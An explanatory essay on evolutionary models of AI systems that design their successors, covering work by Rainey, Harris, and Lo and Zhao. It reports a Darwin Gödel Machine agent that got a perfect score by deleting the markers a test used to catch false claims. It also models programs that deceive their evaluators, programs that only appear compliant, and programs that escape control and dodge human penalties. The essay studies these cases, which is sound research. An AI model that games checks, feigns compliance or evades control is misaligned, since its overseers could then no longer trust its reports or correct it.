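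On that account the new evolving unit is made of AI, but Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has proposed one that combines people and AI. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also produce a new, higher-level unit of selection. AI might easily bring about the first kind without the second. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could lead to the second kind, with selection acting on the human–AI combination as a whole.

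Their model is the complex cell, which began when one microbe took in another. The inner microbe's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. A mother passes her mitochondria to her children in the egg, so they reach the next generation only if she reproduces. This shared inheritance gives the cell and its mitochondria a common evolutionary interest in her having children.

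AI would need a comparable route from parent to child, and Rainey suggests copying the contents of the parents' AI devices to their children's devices. Suppose half of all families use assistant A and have 2.2 children on average, while the other half use B and have 1.8. If every child receives a copy of the family's assistant, A's share rises from 50% to 55% in one generation. If the children instead grow up and choose between A and B at random, the share returns to 50%, so the difference in family size has no lasting effect on the mix.

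Unlike mitochondria, which descend from a microbe that once lived independently, AI began as a human product. Rainey has since proposed a category for cases like AI, the "autogenic" transition, in which a lineage generates a new component itself and comes to pass it on reliably from parent to offspring. Human–AI combinations would still have to vary as units, pass on their differences from parent to offspring, and reproduce at different rates.

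Nobody has shown that human–AI combinations meet these conditions. That would require evidence that children inherit their parents' particular AI, that the inherited differences persist, and that they affect how many children people have. Current practice suggests otherwise. Companies update a model for all its users at once, which removes differences between families, and they replace models many times within one human generation. An assistant also gains users through sales, whether or not its current users have children. Growing dependence on AI would not by itself make people and AI a single reproducing unit, since people have depended on wheat for thousands of years without forming one with it. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement of the 2025 paper, calls the idea "still speculative".

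If AI came to depend on human reproduction, the danger that worries Müller and colleagues would shrink, because an AI that left its family childless would have no descendants either. But selection would favour whichever human–AI combination left the most descendants, so an assistant that steered its owners towards larger families could spread even if it made them miserable.

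## Mathematical models of AI systems that design their successors, 2026

AI systems already do part of the work of producing new AI systems, and two mathematical models from 2026 describe what would happen if they did nearly all of it. Kenneth Harris, of University College London, studied what a population of programs that design their successors eventually becomes. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how fast such a population adapts. Both models combine selection with directed variation, and the results of both depend heavily on how new designs are scored.

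### Systems that already write new versions

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions to a problem by having a language model propose changes to a program. People choose the problem and supply the automatic test that scores each version. AlphaEvolve normally improves these solutions, not its own code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same cycle to the coding agent itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code after proving that the change was an improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a workable version until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tests a change instead of proving that it helps. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes how the system archives a modified coding agent if it is new in an interesting way. The archive also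 keeps older agents, so the system can return to one whose first descendants were disappointing.

The agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Their designers fixed those rules and chose the programming tests. In two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, the program can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Such a program controls more of its own variation, but it still needs a measure of success.

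Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe how one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a test meant to catch agents that falsely claimed to have used a tool. The descendant achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims, but the underlying fault remained.

Lo and Zhao also see a resemblance to evolution in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents tried different approaches in September 2026, shared what they found and built on promising results. They reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 hours formalising and checking it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The agents developed new ideas from earlier ones, as in Campbell's theory of creative thought, but did not design new agents.

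### A tree of designs with no way back

Standard models of biological evolution assume a limited set of genotypes and small mutations that later mutations can reverse. Even in these models, the type with the most offspring doesn't always win. Suppose fitness depends on two traits and falls off smoothly on every side of a peak. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris's paper, includes a formula for how fast a population around such a peak eventually grows:

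growth per generation = *f*ₘₐₓ × 2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))

Here *f*ₘₐₓ is the fitness at the top of the peak, and *ν* is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. If a narrow peak has a top fitness of 2 and *ν* is 1, the population shrinks by 24% per generation, because most offspring land on the slopes. On a lower but much broader peak, with a top fitness of 1.2 and *ν* of 0.01, the population grows by 9% per generation. Biologists call this advantage of broader peaks "survival of the flattest", and Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

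An AI that redesigns its successor can make a far larger change than a mutation can, and Harris thinks the change is effectively irreversible. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits. Nearly all of them would crash or run forever without doing anything useful, but he expects that many of the rest could design descendants. As programs become more complex, a line of them has almost no chance of returning to an earlier design.

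He therefore represents AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree whose branches never rejoin. Each program has certain probabilities of producing particular successors. People can't control those probabilities, which depend on the program's code, but they can control its fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants.

Harris defines the lineage exponent to predict which branches last. Let *Z*(*s*) be the size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from one copy. The lineage exponent is the value that *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows, which is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation.

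Suppose program P has a fitness of 3, but the successors it designs all have a fitness of 1. Program Q has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generations later | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of P's lineage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of Q's lineage | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 512 |

P's lineage exponent is 1 and Q's is 2, so Q starts slowly but eventually overtakes P. Someone who allocated computing power after one generation would have favored P.

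The exponent is a geometric mean, so bad generations lower it more than they would lower an arithmetic mean. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, the lineage quadruples every two generations, which gives an exponent of 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 overtakes it, although the arithmetic mean of 1 and 4 is 2.5. In some lineages the average never converges because good and bad periods keep getting longer, so Harris uses upper and lower limits for them.

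The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a practical system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses a similar idea. It guides its search by how productive an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants) is. It can only estimate this from a limited search, whereas the lineage exponent concerns an unlimited future.

A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. In one of Harris's examples, a program with a fitness of 1 has two kinds of successor, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Their own successors are 0.25 higher or lower, the next generation 0.125, and so on. The line that improves at every step approaches a fitness of 2, but a line that starts with the 0.5 successor can never get above 1, even if it improves at every later step. Every line in which fitness has dropped even once eventually shrinks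 to a negligible share of the population.

### When fitness falls and when it must rise

The assumptions so far don't guarantee that fitness will increase. The simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which every program designs exactly one successor. If the fitnesses of successive programs are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the average falls towards zero. There is only one kind of program at any time, so the Price equation's selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire decline. People who allocate computing power can reduce the population, but they have no better design to favour.

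An AI might design a worse successor because, as Harris points out, a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards long-term success. Designers can also make mistakes, and his model doesn't assume that an AI understands what will get its successors more computing power.

He then looks for conditions that rule out such a decline. Under "*η*-locking", every program has at least a fixed probability, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value and that nearly the whole population ends up close to it.

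Suppose, for example, that the fitness limit is 2 and *η* is 0.1. Even a program with a fitness of 2 sends a tenth of its offspring into locked lines, so unlocked designs multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 multiplies by 1.9, so it eventually outnumbers both the unlocked designs and every locked line of lower fitness. The same argument applies to locked lines with a fitness of 1.95, 1.99 or any other value between 1.9 and 2.

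The drawback is that locked copies take over the population in the long run, so a shrinking share of it designs anything new. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also protects earlier designs, but the archived agents can still be parents of new agents and don't fill the population with copies of themselves.

A weaker condition is that every program has a probability of at least *η* of producing a successor no worse than itself. With the same numbers, this guarantees only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the population could shrink by up to 80% per generation. Average fitness may also keep rising and falling forever.

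Without an upper limit on fitness, even locking doesn't ensure that poor programs disappear. A new design might be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber every earlier locked line, and most of those offspring might be useless. This could happen again with the next very successful design. It would be wasteful for ordinary software, but much more serious if one bad program could cause a catastrophe. Harris therefore suggests that people may be safer if they limit how much any program can reproduce.

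### Deception and objective tests

Harris treats usefulness to people as a separate quantity that may be only partly predictable from fitness. If average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and can't become infinitely bad, it converges to the level typical of the fittest programs, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that this level is high.

His next model splits fitness into two parts:

*f* = *f*(capability) + *f*(deception)

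The second part is the extra computing power a program gains by misleading the people who evaluate it. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 3. A fully capable program has a fitness of 10 if it is honest and 13 if it is fully deceptive. Under locking, fitness converges to 13, which requires both maximum capability and maximum deception.

Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Deception always benefits a program, however capable the program is, and people never respond to it. Harris also assumes that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. If inspectors caught deceptive programs often enough, as in the small model of dishonest assistants, deception would be a disadvantage, and the same theorem would imply that honesty prevails, provided honest designs could still arise.

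Harris's remedy is to remove human judgement from reproduction. If programs received computing power according to their performance on a well-defined computational task, impressing a person would not help them get more. He accepts that they might still exploit faults in the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. He claims only that such a test would not specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

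### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao start from a population whose members all face the same uncertain environment. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, gives an example in which copies of an agent must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct that gets in the way. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. Copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others leave no descendants.

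A copy that always finishes the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any individual can do. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule. Copies then succeed only 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some always survive.

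Lo and Zhao use "growth regret" for what a lineage loses by behaving in any other way. If *p* is the probability that the environment rewards finishing the task, and *f* is the share of copies that finish it, then:

growth regret = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is relative entropy again, with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. For a lineage that splits its copies evenly when *p* is 0.8, it is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 per generation.

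Suppose each successful copy leaves two descendants. An evenly split lineage stays the same size, because half its copies double and the other half leave nothing. The lineage with an 80–20 split typically multiplies by 1.6 in four generations out of five and by 0.4 in the other. Over five generations it grows by a factor of 1.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.62, or about 21% per generation, and the natural logarithm of 1.21 is 0.19.

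### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao then change the environment and compare how quickly growth regret falls under three kinds of evolution. At first, most of the population behaves in the way that suited the old environment, but a few members happen to suit the new one.

Darwinian evolution here means that behaviour is fixed and only the shares of the two lineages change. In Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its descendants start from there. In agent-directed evolution, that lineage also produces several variants of itself in each generation, keeps the best one and lets it learn. The agent decides how many variants.

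In the main example, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and one member in 10,000 is already adapted. Learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a single variant can close at most half of it. The table gives the number of generations until only 1% of the initial growth regret remains, averaged over 200,000 simulated histories.

| Kind of evolution | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
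| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage is very rare at the start. If nobody had the new behaviour to begin with, only learning could produce it, as with the better fish hook.

The ranking depends on how fast learning is. Lo and Zhao prove that Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − *e*^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. In the example Δ is 0.081, so learning has to close more than 7.8%. If it closes only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Slow learning hinders selection because the poorly adapted lineage improves just enough to avoid being replaced.

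Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution in the model, but this result largely follows from the model's assumptions. Variation is very strongly directed, since every variant moves towards the best behaviour and only the distance varies. An evaluator also identifies the closest variant without error. Harris, by contrast, allows for successors that are worse than their parents.

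Each extra variant adds less than the one before. If one variant can close nearly the whole gap, the gain from *n* variants is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*. This sum is 1 for one variant, about 2.9 for ten and 5.2 for a hundred. If a variant can close at most half the gap, the gain on the same scale never exceeds 0.69, and the first variant supplies 0.31 of that.

An agent whose search uses up resources should therefore search less when a problem is hard. Lo and Zhao work out a case in which each variant takes 5% of the resources of a round of learning, and learning closes 10% of the gap. The agent uses the fewest resources with nine variants if a variant can close the whole gap, five if it can close half and three if it can close a fifth. If a variant can close only 0.5%, the agent should not search at all.

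### Faster progress towards the wrong target

The most important result for safety is about an evaluator with the wrong target. If the environment rewards finishing the task 80% of the time, but the evaluator scores variants by how close they come to an even split, the agent converges on an even split. Its score keeps improving, and improves faster with more variants, but its true growth regret levels off at 0.19. Better search can't correct the error because it relies on the same evaluator.

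The population can still recover if some members have the right behaviour and selection depends on real outcomes. Recovery takes longer when the error is smaller. If one member in 10,000 behaves correctly and the rest have settled on an even split, the correct lineage reaches half the population after roughly 9.2 ÷ 0.193, or 48 generations. If the evaluator's target is 0.78 instead of 0.5, the growth regret is only about 0.0012, and the same recovery takes around 7,700 generations. A small error reduces growth only slightly, so selection hardly acts against it, even if the error does serious harm that doesn't affect reproduction.

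In this model, "right" means whatever the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment can teach an agent bad conduct as effectively as a good one can teach good conduct. If customers reward flattery, for example, recovery through selection would restore flattery.

They also ask how long good conduct would last under later training. They consider an agent that learns by counting how often each choice has been rewarded. In an invented example, an agent has been rewarded 90 times for obedience and 10 times for task completion, so it obeys about 90% of the time. Developers then train it in an environment that rewards only finished tasks. After 40 more rewards, task completion accounts for 50 of the 140 total, and the agent disobeys about 36% of the time. After 80, it disobeys half the time. An agent that forgets its early experience would change faster.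 A built-in prohibition would not erode this way, but the agent couldn't unlearn it if the rule proved mistaken.

### Whether objective criteria protect people

Harris wants to replace human judgement with objective tests, while Lo and Zhao warn against relying on existing benchmarks and call for independent evaluation and human oversight. Harris is concerned that a program can gain by misleading its judge, whereas Lo and Zhao are concerned that a judge may be honest and consistent but measure the wrong thing. An automatic test can do that as easily as a person can.

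Harris's remedy of removing people from the evaluation doesn't protect those who later rely on its results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers show. The agent exploited an automatic check, which is reward hacking in Harris's terms, but anyone who trusted the score would have believed that the agent no longer made false claims.

Objective criteria work best where the test closely matches what people want. A mathematical proof that passes a correct checker is valid regardless of how persuasive its author is. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. There is no comparable checker for whether a sales agent treats customers fairly, and for such work human reviewers have to look for harm that the tests miss. If the reviewers' approval also decides which systems receive more computing power, the incentive to deceive that Harris describes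 returns.

Lo and Zhao (2026) model this problem in another companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using four hypothetical types of AI system. Self-directed systems use all their resources to reproduce. Compliant systems lose 10% of their growth by helping people, systems that only appear compliant lose 15% by keeping up the pretence, and systems that escape control lose 20% by reproducing elsewhere. People reduce the reproduction of systems they judge to be self-directed, but misjudge one system in ten. The table shows each type's growth as a share of what it would be without these losses or people's intervention.

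| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Only appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Self-direction remains the best strategy if the penalty is weak. If it is very strong, pretence is best, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake but never catch a well-disguised one. Genuine compliance is best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5% and a good disguise still carried a 15% handicap, even the strongest penalty would favour compliance over pretence under the same formula.

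People may also lose the power to impose penalties. If helping people reduces a system's growth by 5% per generation and brings no reward, its numbers relative to self-directed systems fall to about 8% of their former level (0.95⁵⁰) after 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao therefore look for ways in which helpfulness could benefit a system without direct control. For example, copies that share weights and machines may all fail together, and if people restore the helpful systems first, those systems are more likely to recover.

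Butler's expectation of kind machines therefore holds only under certain conditions. An AI that depends on people to restore it gains nothing from kindness if they restore kind and unkind systems alike, and it no longer needs them for this once it can restore itself. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, humans secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. The outcomes differed because of when failures occurred. Early failures slowed the growth of the AI population and gave the human population time to grow. The 52% is not a forecast, because the starting values are invented.

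### Assumptions that real AI development breaks

| Assumption | Model | Real AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Designs never merge, and no one reuses parts of old ones | Harris | Developers merge models and borrow code and methods |
| Programs don't respond to one another or to people | Harris | Agents can communicate, and companies copy successful rivals |
| A locked copy keeps its fitness for ever | Harris | An unchanged model loses users when better ones appear |
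| People only allocate computing power | Harris | People also choose research aims, data and designs |
| Copies that make the wrong choice leave no descendants | Lo and Zhao | A mistake usually costs a model some of its users, not all |
| Every new variant moves towards the evaluator's target | Lo and Zhao | Many changes make a system worse |
| The ability to learn and search stays the same | Lo and Zhao | A better system may also be better at making improvements |

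If old models lose fitness as rivals improve, keeping every model developers make no longer guarantees that average fitness will rise, so Harris's convergence result may fail. Merging models also undermines the lineage exponent, because a merged model belongs to several lineages, and a useful part can survive after the program that first contained it has died out.

The warning about wrong targets depends on fewer assumptions. It applies whenever an evaluator has a consistent error and guides a search, whether the search is run by an AI agent, a genetic algorithm or a team of engineers. If improved systems also searched better, they would reach the wrong target sooner, and people would have less time to notice the error.
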